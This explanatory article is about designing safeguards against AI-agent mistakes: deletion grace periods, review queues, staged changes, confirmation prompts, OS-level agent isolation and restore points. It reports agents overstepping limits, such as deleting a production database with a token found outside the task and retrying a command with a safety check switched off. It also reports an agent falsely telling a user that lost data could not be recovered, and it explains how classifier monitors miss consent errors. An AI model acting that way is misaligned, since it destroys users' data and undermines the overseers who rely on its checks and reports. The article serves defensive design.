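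The backups seemed to be gone too. According to Information Age, Crane said Railway had stored them in the same volume and the latest one he could recover was three months old. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the database or any backups. Abdelwahab later explained that the command had triggered cascading deletions that made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps disaster backups at a separate site. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. The disruption had lasted about 30 hours.

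Railway then extended the same 48-hour grace period to volume deletions made through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, an overeager agent can no longer wipe out data with a single request.

The recovery went well, but it depended on a copy the customer couldn't reach and on a chief executive's attention. Crane's post about the deletion had millions of views. With the grace period, he could have cancelled the deletion himself. His customers might still have lost access to their bookings for a while, since soft delete protects data but doesn't necessarily keep a service running.

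### Put the delay beneath every interface

Railway already had the protection PocketOS needed, a delay before deletion, but only for people who used the dashboard. Automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out commands immediately, which is reasonable when a programmer has written the script for that purpose. Cooper described volumeDelete as a legacy API endpoint that lacked the delay, and an agent can find an old endpoint as easily as a new one.

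The delay should therefore be part of the service that stores the data, so that it applies to the dashboard, the command line and every version of the API. Facebook took this approach with DELF, a system through which its products delete data. It replaced code that deleted directly from the company's databases (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, *DELF*, 2020). Before deleting anything, DELF records it so that engineers can restore it.

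Gmail's API has one command that moves a message to the trash and another that deletes it immediately and permanently. Google's developer documentation page *Method* recommends the trash command. The permanent command requires full access to the mailbox, so an organization can prevent the agent from using it by granting a narrower permission.

Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and doesn't leave a token on the user's disk. Abdelwahab's claim that this means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The agent in April went looking for a token unrelated to its task, and a safer set of tools wouldn't stop an agent from doing the same if such a token were still on the machine.

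### How long the grace period should be

A 48-hour delay before deletion becomes final is plenty for a database whose customers complain within minutes, but too short for an archive that someone opens once a quarter. It can even be too short for ordinary office files, since a deletion at 6 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the office reopens on Monday.

The grace period G has to cover the time D until somebody notices the error and the time R that this person needs to cancel the deletion:

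D + R ≤ G

The time it takes to notice a mistake (D) varies a great deal. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues describe several incidents at Facebook in which faulty code deleted the wrong data. When a cleanup job removed about 100 million records of users' devices, automatic alerts revealed the mistake the same day. In another case, users reported missing Instagram photos, and engineers learned within 10 days that about 17,000 had been lost. DELF, Facebook's deletion framework, restored the data in both cases. An earlier bug deleted hundreds of millions of videos over 100 days before anyone found it. Engineers couldn't yet use DELF to restore such data, so the recovery took more than ten teams 70 days, and some videos were lost because the backups didn't go back far enough. Another bug involving videos went unnoticed for two years, far longer than DELF keeps its records.

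Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common grace periods. In its experience, people report or detect most hijacked accounts and data problems within 60 days, so it sees little reason to wait longer. Netflix's deletion system allows recovery within 30 days, according to InfoQ (2025).

These figures come from human users and faulty code. An organization that runs agents should collect its own, and the invented example below shows how to use them. A company's agents wrongly delete 100 files a year. In total, they delete 20 GB of data a day, mostly correctly, and storage costs $0.10 per gigabyte per month. The third column is 20 GB multiplied by the number of days. The last column is the added yearly storage cost of each step divided by the number of additional files it saves.

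| Grace period | Files reported in time, of 100 | Deleted data in storage | Cost per additional file saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| 48 hours | 45 | 40 GB | $1 |
| 7 days | 70 | 140 GB | $5 |
| 30 days | 91 | 600 GB | $26 |
| 60 days | 97 | 1,200 GB | $120 |
| 90 days | 98 | 1,800 GB | $720 |

If recreating a lost file costs $300 on average, the company should choose 60 days over 30, but 90 days isn't worth the extra storage. For files that cost much more to recreate, such as a live database, 90 days may be worth it.

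Real records of this kind are biased. If a company already empties its trash after 30 days, few people will ask for a file on day 40, because they know it is gone. Thirty days will then look long enough in the records. To find the later cases, the company has to ask people about lost files they never reported.

It may be easier to shorten D than to lengthen G. If the service notifies the owner of a deleted file, she might restore it that afternoon. The service could also start counting G only when she has seen the notice, or count only working days. For work that repeats on a schedule, G should be longer than the cycle. If someone uses a template on the first of each month, they may not notice for a month that it is gone, and a trash folder that keeps files for 30 days may already have erased it.

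### Keeping deleted data without keeping it forever

People also delete things because they want them gone, and privacy law often requires a company to comply. A long grace period can conflict with both the user's wish and the law. Google calls lazy deletion impractical for systems that must guarantee to destroy data within a reasonable time.

Large services set a deadline for final deletion that includes the grace period. Google Cloud commits to deleting customers' data within about 180 days, including a recovery period of up to 30 days. Facebook's policy allowed 90 days to carry out a deletion and up to another 90 days to remove backup copies.

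The records that make recovery possible may end up in backups that are kept longer than the records themselves. DELF therefore encrypts the records with a key that changes every day, and it keeps each key for only 90 days. Once a key is deleted, nobody can read the records it protected, even if a copy survives.

An agent may also cut the grace period short. Suppose a user asks it to free up disk space and it empties the trash, which is full of files it deleted by mistake the day before. A person who clicks "Empty trash" has at least decided that she no longer needs the contents, but the agent may only have noticed that they take up a lot of space.

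The simplest remedy is to let an agent move items to the trash but not permanently delete them. If a user wants to erase a scan of her passport today, she can do it herself, through a login that the agent can't use. A second layer of soft delete below the trash would also help, as long as the agent has no permissions there. The agent shouldn't have permission to change the settings either, since it could get around the grace period by cutting it from 30 days to zero.

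### Make a pending deletion look pending

Soft delete can confuse whoever requested the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a post on Railway's support forum, the user meirelon described a volume that still appeared in every listing after the command line displayed a message that it was deleted and the API returned "true". Meirelon tried again through the API, then attached the volume to a new service, deleted it from there, and deleted the service too.

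An automated reply from Railway explained that the first attempt had worked. The volume was in its 48-hour grace period, and Railway had emailed a link to restore it. Meirelon accepted this and suggested a better message, "queued for deletion — retained for 48h". That message would have ended the investigation at the first attempt instead of the fifth.

The thread doesn't mention an agent, but agents seem likely to make the same error because they also check their work by rechecking the system. An agent that sees the volume still listed may conclude that the command failed and look for a stronger one. If it uses a command that skips the grace period, the volume loses that protection.

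The reply to a delete command should state that the deletion is pending, when it becomes final, and how to cancel it. Listings should show the same status. A repeated delete command should return the original deadline and change nothing. Emailing the owner also helps because it reaches a person, though it may not if an agent sorts the owner's mail.

Agents can also wrongly report that lost data can't be recovered. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, and told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). Crane's backups had also looked lost. A person who has just lost data needs a list of the available copies that comes directly from the storage service.

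### Thirty seconds to stop an email

Gmail's Undo Send, the best-known delay for an action that can't be reversed, holds each message for a few seconds so that the user can cancel it. The feature began as an experiment and was off by default for most users when it became a regular setting, according to Google's *Undo Send for Gmail on the web* (2015). The delay is now five seconds by default, and users can extend it to 10, 20 or 30 seconds, as Levine explains in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023). The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns that nobody can recall the message once the delay ends.

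A 30-second undo window suits a person who has just pressed Send, because she is still looking at the screen and often notices a missing attachment or a wrong name right away. When an agent sends the message, she may be using another program or at lunch. If she checks on the agent every 30 minutes, the chance that a check falls within a given 30-second window is 1 in 60, and she would still have to spot the error and click Undo in time. Levine's instructions cover only Gmail's website and phone app, so an agent that sends through the API probably gets no undo window.

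A 30-second window may still be long enough for an automatic check like DeAction's, which took about seven seconds per step. But if the safeguard is a person's review, the message has to wait until that person has had a real chance to read it. If the agent works overnight, the message could have to wait until nine the next morning.

Some messages can't wait that long. A reply about a server failure is useless the next day, so the user needs a way to mark urgent tasks in advance, perhaps with a list of people the agent may write to without delay.

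### Drafts and review queues

An email that the agent saves as a draft stays unsent until somebody sends it, with no time limit. If the user forgets about it, the draft never goes out, whereas with Undo Send the email goes out anyway. When an agent writes to outsiders, a late email is usually better than one nobody has checked.

In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen proposes extending this to other services. A program between the agent and the services would save emails as drafts, mark calendar entries as tentative and queue chat messages. In one example, an agent that helps with recruiting reads 15 emails and produces eight replies, three interview appointments, five status updates and a message to the hiring manager. These 17 actions wait until a person approves, edits or rejects each one. Miclchen guesses that the review would take three to five minutes for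 an hour of the agent's work. Nobody has measured this, and a reviewer who skims 17 items in three minutes spends about ten seconds on each.

The agent also has to take into account that the actions are pending. If it acts as though a candidate has received her invitation, it may send a reminder about an email she has never seen. Miclchen considers two solutions. The program can show the agent which actions are pending, which makes the agent's task harder, or it can show the agent a simulated world in which every action has already happened. The simulation breaks down when the reviewer rejects an action that later steps relied on. For example, if the reviewer rejects a Tuesday interview, the queue should also hold back the email that asks the candidate to bring her portfolio that day. To do this, the program has to record which actions depend on which.

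### Previews and staged changes

A *preview*, or dry run, works out what a command would do without doing it. A preview that listed real file locations would have exposed the faulty script in the September deletion. Previews are easy to run, but they can go out of date. If the agent previews a cleanup at noon and runs it at one, the command may also delete files that arrived in between. The program should therefore save the list from the preview and delete only the files on it that haven't changed since.

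*Staging* goes further and saves the proposed changes themselves, ready to apply. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project, such as a new service or the removal of a database, and shows a before-and-after comparison. The changes take effect only when the user deploys them, and she can discard individual changes first. In September, Railway added a similar review to the command line for edits to a project's variables (*Changelog #0306*, 2026).

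For files, the agent can work in a staged copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that diverts every change the agent makes into separate storage. When the agent reads a file it has edited, it gets the edited version, so its pending changes don't confuse it. The user's files don't change until she accepts the changes. YoloFS shows her the net result, which makes review easier when the agent has rewritten the same paragraph several times.

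The comparison has to suit the kind of file. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a system for office work, shows changed lines for plain text, changed cells for spreadsheets and individual slides for presentations. It also records a fingerprint of the version each change started from, so it can detect whether a colleague has edited the file in the meantime.

Two sets of staged changes can also contradict each other without touching the same lines. For example, one coding agent may rename a function while another adds a line that uses the old name. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that combines the agent's changes with everyone else's in a private copy, where it can then run a check such as compiling the program. If the check fails, the system leaves the user's files unchanged and returns the error to the agent. This catches some of the conflicts that a three-way merge misses, at least in code,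 but compiling can't detect errors such as a room booked for the wrong day.

Some systems can apply a set of file changes all together or not at all, but they can't do this once the set includes an email. Suppose an agent has staged a new launch date in the calendar and the planning document, along with an email to the venue. If the email goes out first and the calendar update then fails, the venue has a date that the team hasn't adopted. The software should apply the reversible changes first, check that they worked, and then send the email.

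## Decide when to ask a person for confirmation

Even with undo, grace periods and review queues, a person still has to approve some actions before they happen, such as a payment due today or a reply to a waiting client. Each request for confirmation takes some of that person's attention, and after enough requests, people approve without reading. Researchers call this decline in attention habituation.

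### The case for undo instead of warnings

Jef Raskin thought that people get so used to OK/Cancel questions that they click OK even when they should cancel. Salon (2000) gives the example of a user who clicks through a warning that the computer is about to erase its main disk. The same habit makes people fast at routine work, so designers can't simply train it away. According to Salon, a general undo facility is far better than asking the question.

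His son Aza Raskin develops the argument in his List Apart article *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. People who often close documents learn to close the window and click the warning's button as a single gesture, so the warning no longer makes them think. A louder warning only makes them want to get rid of it faster. He also objects to prompts that require typing. The game Guild Wars, for example, makes players type a character's name before deleting the character, and he argues that they then concentrate on the typing rather than on whether they want to delete the character.

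Platt goes further in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* and wants to abolish confirmation dialogs. He writes that he has never seen anyone click No.

The Raskins are right about actions that software can reverse, but for other actions, a designer still needs to know whether people ever heed a warning.

### Browser warnings that people heed

Browsers warn people about dangerous websites but usually let them continue. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to about 25.4 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often users continued to the site.

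| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore heeded five of the six warnings, which contradicts Platt. Warnings about malicious and fake sites were almost always correct. Certificate warnings often appeared because a harmless site's server was set up badly, and people who see these false alarms may learn to ignore correct warnings.

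Chrome also repeated its certificate warning at every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that a user had accepted a site. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the repetition made Chrome's users less attentive. The repetition can't explain the whole 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers, because Chrome didn't let people bypass the warning on some important sites, where they would probably have been more careful. That difference could account for up to 15 of the points.

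Extra clicks did little to stop people. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, but 84% of users who made the first two also made the third. People seem to decide once and then click whatever is necessary. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's technical details. Chrome explained the specific problem in the main text of its warning, and the share of warnings users ignored ranged from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an unknown issuer. Firefox put the explanation in a later dialog, and the type of problem made little difference there.

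These results come from volunteers who shared their usage data. Chrome installations that displayed any certificate warnings averaged about four in roughly five weeks, while a busy agent can produce that many approval requests in a minute.

### Prompts that force people to look

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of repetition by paying people to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. One field just counted the answers so far, and the only available answer was Yes. After many repetitions, the field instead told people to click No.

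| Dialog | Share who clicked No the first time |
|---|---|
| Plain | 14% |
| Field in yellow on black | 15% |
| Animated highlight, then a delay before Yes works | 59% |
| User has to swipe the mouse across the field | 58% |
| User has to retype the field | 73% |

The yellow text had worked surprisingly well in an earlier experiment, where each person saw the dialog only once. Its advantage disappeared with repetition, as Aza Raskin would have predicted. But forcing people to interact with the important words worked much better than he expected.

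However, noticing an instruction is easier than judging whether an action is wise, and a prompt that takes more effort to answer can also put people off harmless actions. In another experiment, a game asked for access to every file on the computer. With a plain dialog, 41 of 81 people agreed, compared with 2 of the 28 who had to retype the request. When the game asked only to store a cookie, 47 of 82 agreed with the plain dialog and 7 of 30 with retyping. Some of those who declined may have decided that the game wasn't worth the typing. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues later called the repetition experiment artificial. That is fair, but a developer approving an agent's fiftieth command may be in a similar state of mind.

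Designers can also vary a prompt's appearance. In earlier work that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues review, a new design made people more alert, but the old habit returned when they saw the old design again. People still get used to warnings that keep changing, but more slowly. According to *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), habituation to routine notifications carries over to security warnings. If an approval request looks like every other notification, people may already be used to it the first time they see it.

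### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. These rates could mean that people aren't reading the prompts, or that nearly all the actions are fine.

Let p be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of good actions that she rejects. Her overall rejection rate r is then

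r = p·d + (1 − p)·f

Suppose 3% of actions are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects all of those and nothing else (d = 1, f = 0), so she approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of prompts at random (d = f = 0.03) also approves 97%, but she lets nearly every wrong action through. To tell the two apart, someone has to measure d by inserting actions known to be wrong.

In an Anthropic coding study, 1,053 paid testers used an agent that asked for permission through prompts. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

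The testers were working in a test environment, so they had little to lose. Some participants in laboratory studies of browser warnings also said they clicked through because they felt safe in the lab. Developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The drop during a session is still worrying, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

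People object more often when Claude Code presents a plan, rejecting 39% of plans. This is probably because they read plans more closely, but plans are also easier to disagree with, and a user may reject a sound one because she prefers another approach.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. In a separate study from February, Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed. This is a reasonable way to supervise slow work, but it wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds.

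### Let software check the routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most confirmation prompts. It lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely. A second AI model, the classifier, checks most other actions before they run. It first makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way or ask the user.

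In the study with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Willison agrees that it is better than constant approval but points out that 11% still got through. Anthropic reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions on real work but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user's request to clean up a code submission doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite its history.

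The classifier can therefore handle most routine actions, but a person should make the decision if the user's consent is in doubt and the damage would be permanent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Keep the agent from answering its own question

An agent that operates the screen can answer a confirmation dialog without a person ever seeing it. Suppose an agent clicks Delete in a contacts program and an "Are you sure?" dialog appears. The agent has already decided to delete the contact, so it will probably click Yes, and the program will treat the click as a person's approval. An agent on the command line can also skip a confirmation prompt by adding an option to the command. Anthropic describes an agent that retried a command with a safety check turned off after the command failed that check.

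The question should therefore go through a channel that the agent can't operate, such as the user's phone or a window that the operating system keeps out of the agent's reach. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the settings that determine when it has to ask.

Code outside the model should enforce the user's answer to a confirmation request. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, demonstrates this with an app that orders tea. Before every tool call, the app runs its own function, which the model can't skip, whatever text it produces. For orders, this function prompts the user to confirm, and if she declines, it raises an error that stops the order.

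Even when the agent can't click the confirmation button, it may influence the person through the wording of the request. An agent that has misunderstood its task may mistakenly describe the files as old copies. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. For the same reason, the software should write the request to a person from the action itself, with the real file names and recipients, and should label any explanation from the agent as the agent's.

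Finally, when nobody is available to answer, such as at night, the agent has to treat a lack of response as a refusal. Claude Code, for example, stops if it is running without a user interface and auto mode repeatedly blocks its actions.

### Apple's risk-based confirmation

Apple has built confirmation into the way its assistant, Siri, uses other apps. Developers describe their apps' actions to Siri through a framework called App Intents. For common actions, they can adopt a *schema*, a standard description that Apple provides. The process Apple describes has five steps:

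1. A developer adopts a schema, such as the one for deleting photos. The schema has built-in risk metadata, which in this case marks the action as destructive. The developer doesn't have to add anything.
2. The user asks Siri for something, and Siri's model chooses an action and fills in the details.
3. Before the action runs, the system combines the risk metadata with the current state of the system to estimate the risk.
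4. If the risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm.
5. If she confirms, the action runs. If she declines, the system never calls the app's code for it.

Whether to ask for confirmation can depend on the system's state as well as the action. Setting a timer seems harmless, but the model can give the timer a text label. If the model has just read a web page with planted instructions, it may copy them into the label, and they will reach the model again when the user later asks for her timers. The system can therefore ask for confirmation before setting a timer in a suspicious situation and set one without asking in an ordinary situation.

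Risk also depends on who else uses the item. Apple (2026) lets developers declare whether the user has shared an item or made it public. For example, Siri may change a personal calendar event without asking but ask before it changes "Crew Lunch", which has other attendees. With a declaration like this, the agent in the shared folder could have asked before it deleted the colleague's draft.

Siri treats an item as private unless the app declares it shared, and it may skip confirmation for private items. If a developer forgets the declaration, Siri may change a team's calendar without asking. Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which treats unclassified tools as irreversible, is safer but would produce more prompts. A compromise would be to treat items as shared by default in apps that offer sharing.

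The system also has to know which action is about to run. Siri calls a named action, such as deleting a photo. Another company's agent that clicks the Delete button in the photo app presumably bypasses this check. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* explains that developers can add their own confirmations. Those confirmations need to reach a person, not just appear on the screen.

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic began extending to most of its Claude apps in late October, works differently:

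| | Siri with App Intents | Claude's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | Type of action, state of the system, whether the item is shared | The proposed action and what the user has asked for |
| Response to a risky action | Asks the user | Blocks it and lets the agent look for another way |
| When the user gets a question | Before the risky action | When the agent asks, or after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
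| Main weakness | Depends on what app developers declare | Can mistake a vague request for consent |

Siri's approach suits short requests from someone holding the phone. Auto mode suits long tasks, because after a wrongly blocked action the agent can usually try once more without interrupting the user. Both are more selective than GitHub's Copilot, whose approvals cover a whole application.

### Count the prompts for each real error

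A designer can estimate how much attention a confirmation policy will require. In this invented example, a company's agents make 10,000 changes a year. Of these, 9,200 can be undone, and 200 of those are wrong. The other 800, mostly emails to customers, are permanent, and 40 of them are wrong. One person reviews all the confirmation prompts, 250 days a year. The example uses Anthropic's detection rates, which are 5% for a reviewer who sees many prompts and 17% for one who sees few.

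| | Ask before every change | Ask only before permanent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per working day | 40 | About 3 |
| Prompts per year | 10,000 | 800 |
| Real errors among them | 240 | 40 |
| Prompts per real error | 42 | 20 |
| Permanent errors caught, of 40 | 2 | 7 |
| Undoable errors caught, of 200 | 10 | 0 |

The selective policy stops five more permanent errors with less than a tenth of the prompts. But it lets through ten reversible errors that the reviewer would have caught, so somebody has to notice and undo them.

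It also leaves her more time for each decision. At ten seconds per prompt, 10,000 prompts take about 28 hours a year. At a minute each, the 800 would take about 13 hours.

But 33 of the 40 permanent errors still get through, so asking less often isn't enough. If better prompts raised her detection rate to 58%, as the swipe did in the repetition experiment, she would catch 23. That estimate is optimistic because a wrong price in an attachment is harder to notice than an instruction to click No.

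The savings also depend on the agent's work. Claude rated only 0.8% of agent actions in Anthropic's sample as irreversible, so asking only before those would mean one prompt per 125 actions. But in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a rule based on their classes produced about as many prompts as asking before every change. A company should test a policy on its own logs before adopting it.

### Place and word the remaining prompts

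For each action that might need a prompt, a designer can go through these steps:

1. *Look for an alternative.* If the user can undo the action, let the agent go ahead and tell her afterwards. If it can wait, put it in a review queue.
2. *Check that a person can add something.* Bravo-Lillo and colleagues identify decisions that software can't make alone, because people differ in the risks they accept or because only the user has the necessary knowledge. She may know which of two customers named Maria Lopez she meant. If an action is never acceptable, the software should block it without asking.
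3. *Ask once the details are final.* A question at the start of a task can cover the plan, but the agent may not know the recipients yet. Approval of the plan shouldn't cover a permanent action that the plan didn't mention.
4. *Tie the approval to the exact action.* If the agent changes the attachment or adds a recipient after the user has approved, the software should ask again.

The prompt itself should name the object, the consequence, the recipients and the recovery route. Suppose an agent is about to email a price list. "The agent wants to use Mail. Allow?" gives the user almost nothing to check. A better prompt would be:

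> Send "Prices 2027 – internal.xlsx" to 214 customers?
> They will be able to see your purchase costs in column F.
> You can't recall the email. You could only send a correction.
>
> [Send to 214 customers] [Keep as draft]

The user can now notice the word "internal", the purchase costs or the number of customers. This information belongs in the prompt itself because hardly anyone in the browser study opened the additional details. The buttons describe what will happen, so someone who reads only the buttons still learns the number of recipients. The safe button keeps the agent's work, which makes it easier to choose when the user is unsure.

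The software can fill in the file name and the number of recipients from the email. It would need a label in the spreadsheet or an automatic check of the contents to recognize that column F contains purchase costs. If it can't determine a consequence, it should tell the user.

For the few actions that could do the most damage, the designer can add a delay or require the user to type the detail most likely to be wrong. Before a database is deleted, for example, typing its name makes the user check whether it is the test copy or the live one. Typing "DELETE" is less useful because it soon becomes a habit and confirms something the user already knows.

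## Provide recovery in the operating system

Undo histories, grace periods and confirmations usually protect one app at a time, but an agent may make changes in several apps and from the command line. Changes to files on the user's computer all pass through the operating system, so it is a good place to limit, record and reverse them.

An operating system can give an agent its own identity, restrict which files and programs it can reach, keep a record that covers every app, and restore files no matter which program changed them. Windows now supports separate agent identities and access restrictions, and provides part of the record. It can also return a whole computer to an earlier state, but Microsoft's documentation doesn't describe using that feature with agents or any command that undoes only an agent's actions.

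### Separate accounts for agents on Windows

People who share a Windows PC often have separate accounts, so one person can't open another's files without permission. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced the same arrangement for agents. The agent runs under its own standard account, which has no administrator rights, and the user shares files with it as she would with another person.

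The agent works in an *agent workspace*, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Copilot Actions, the first agent to use it, does jobs such as sorting vacation photos or organizing the Downloads folder, according to Microsoft (2025). While it runs, the user can keep working, watch the agent or take over. Anyone who shuts down the PC during a Copilot task may see a warning that "someone else is still using this PC", because Windows treats the agent as another user.

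Separate sessions also prevent some of the errors that happen when a person and an agent share a desktop. For example, if the agent presses the undo shortcut in its own session, it can't delete a sentence the user just typed in hers.

The separation is weaker for files. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six personal folders that an agent can read and write: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In newer preview versions, the user can set each agent to always have access, ask every time, or never have access. The setting covers all six folders together, and no option is read-only. A user who lets an agent tidy her Downloads therefore also lets it change her Documents. The agent can also open any folder that every account on the PC can open.

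The tools an agent calls have limits too. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, an MCP server that runs in the agent's session can't reach the user's settings, passwords or open windows, but it can use the internet. When the user gives one server access to her files, every other server that the same host application uses gets it too. A user who approves a file-sorting tool may not realize that a web-search tool can now read the same files.

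In December 2025, Microsoft still described the workspace as a preview, with the setting off by default. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reports that a related product, Microsoft Execution Containers, became generally available in October. These containers restrict what an agent or its code can do. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main kinds of isolation. Process isolation runs a piece of code within limits in the user's own session, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent already uses it. Session isolation gives the agent a separate session and account, but the first version supported only sessions without a visible desktop, so it could not run agents that click.

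A developer sets the limits by listing which folders the agent may read and which it may also write to. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the live server's configuration, but the container blocks any attempt to change that configuration, regardless of the model's output.

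A rule like this could have protected the developer who lost 48,218 files in September. With the test copy writable and the originals read-only, the script should have failed at the first link, provided the container checked where the link led. That check is worth testing. In June, before the general release, Microsoft warned on the project's GitHub page that some generated rules were too permissive and that nobody should rely on them for security yet.

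### A log without the old files

Microsoft's principles for agents require Windows to distinguish an agent's actions from the user's and verify them with a tamper-evident log. In the preview, administrators can use their existing event-log tools to track what agent accounts do, according to Microsoft (2025).

This works best when the agent has its own account. A coding agent often runs in the developer's session, where its changes can look like the developer's own. Windows can tag the agent's processes, but Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that Entra, the company's identity service, will eventually help tell agents and people apart.

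An operating system needs snapshots to restore deleted files, because restoring a file takes a copy of its contents. A log can show that the agent's account deleted "Draft 3" at 14:02, which is useful for finding the damage, but even a perfect log may not contain the draft itself.

### How snapshots save space

Most systems take snapshots using *copy-on-write*, because copying a whole disk before every task would be slow and would soon fill the disk. A disk stores data in small blocks, and when the system takes a snapshot, it only records which blocks make up the files at that moment. When a program later overwrites one of those blocks, the system first copies the old contents to a reserved area. To read the snapshot, it combines the saved blocks with the ones that haven't changed. Some file systems avoid this copying by writing the new data to a free block and leaving the old block in place.

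A snapshot therefore takes up roughly as much space as the data that has changed since it was taken. If a user has 200 GB of files and the agent rewrites 3 GB of them, the snapshot grows to about 3 GB. Rewriting the same blocks ten times takes no more space than rewriting them once. A deletion takes almost no extra space at first, because the old blocks stay on the disk until the space is needed for something else.

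Restoring can take seconds or much longer, depending on whether the system has to preserve later snapshots, as Brown and Patterson found with their mail server.

Snapshots contain only what is on the disk. They omit text that the user has typed but not saved, and they may capture a database halfway through a change. The Volume Shadow Copy Service in Windows reduces the second problem by letting programs bring their files into a consistent state before the snapshot.

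### Restoring a whole Windows PC

Windows 11 uses this service for *point-in-time restore*, which became generally available in June. By default, Windows creates a restore point every 24 hours and keeps it for up to 72 hours, using at most 2% of the disk (Vargas, 2026, *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available*). The feature is on by default on most home PCs with a system drive of at least 200 GB, but off by default on company PCs until Windows version 26H2. An older feature, System Restore, doesn't affect personal files, so it can't bring back a document that an agent has deleted.

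To use point-in-time restore, somebody has to restart the PC in its recovery environment, enter the encryption key if the disk has one, and choose a restore point. Windows Latest's *Point-in-time restore is now available in Windows 11* (2025) reports that a restore in a preview version took about 30 minutes on a PC with very few apps.

The default settings leave little time to notice an error. Let T be the time between restore points, K the time Windows keeps them, and D the time until someone notices. The latest restore point from before the error can be up to T older than the error itself, so it is certain to exist only if

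D + T ≤ K

If Windows creates a restore point every 24 hours (T) and keeps each one for 72 hours (K), recovery is guaranteed only if the user notices the mistake within 48 hours (D). Suppose an agent deletes a folder at 6 p.m. on Friday and the user notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. She can recover it only if Windows created a restore point in the nine hours before the deletion. If the agent has rewritten a lot of data, Windows may remove that restore point early, because it deletes old ones when they reach the space limit.

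A restore also discards every change to the system drive since the restore point. The average loss is D + T/2, so if the user notices an error after a day, she loses about 36 hours of work. Companies with the Enterprise edition can create restore points every four hours, but that only reduces the average loss to 26 hours because most of it comes from D. Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows* warns that passwords and encryption keys also revert, and possibly recent security updates. The log of the agent's actions presumably reverts too if it is on the same drive, so an administrator should save a copy elsewhere first.

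The restore doesn't change files on other drives or in cloud services such as OneDrive. This protects newer work in the cloud, but it also means the restore won't repair a OneDrive file that an agent has damaged.

Point-in-time restore is therefore a last resort for agent errors, suitable when an agent has left a PC unusable or destroyed files worth more than everything done since. Vargas presents it mainly as a way to fix faulty updates, drivers and settings, for which it seems well suited.

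Restoring a whole machine makes more sense when only the agent uses it. Windows 365 for Agents gives an agent a PC in Microsoft's cloud, which Microsoft describes as having a dedicated agent account and an audit trail. Cloud PCs in the Windows 365 Enterprise plan have restore points that last up to a month, including ones that an administrator can create manually, such as just before a risky task. A company should check that its agents' machines have the same feature. If they do, it can restore an agent's machine without affecting anyone's desktop, but this won't undo the agent's edits to shared documents.

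### Restore the agent along with its files

After a restore, the agent's memory may no longer match the computer. Suppose the agent converts a folder of spreadsheets and the user then restores the old ones. If the agent's context still includes a record of the conversion, the agent may carry on as if the converted files still existed.

Saving the running program as well can keep the two consistent. Tools such as CRIU and DMTCP create *process checkpoints*, which contain a program's memory and the other information it needs to resume where it stopped. A full checkpoint is about as large as the memory the program uses, often several gigabytes for a browser. It also can't restore the other end of a network connection, so a web page may resume in a login session that the server has since closed.

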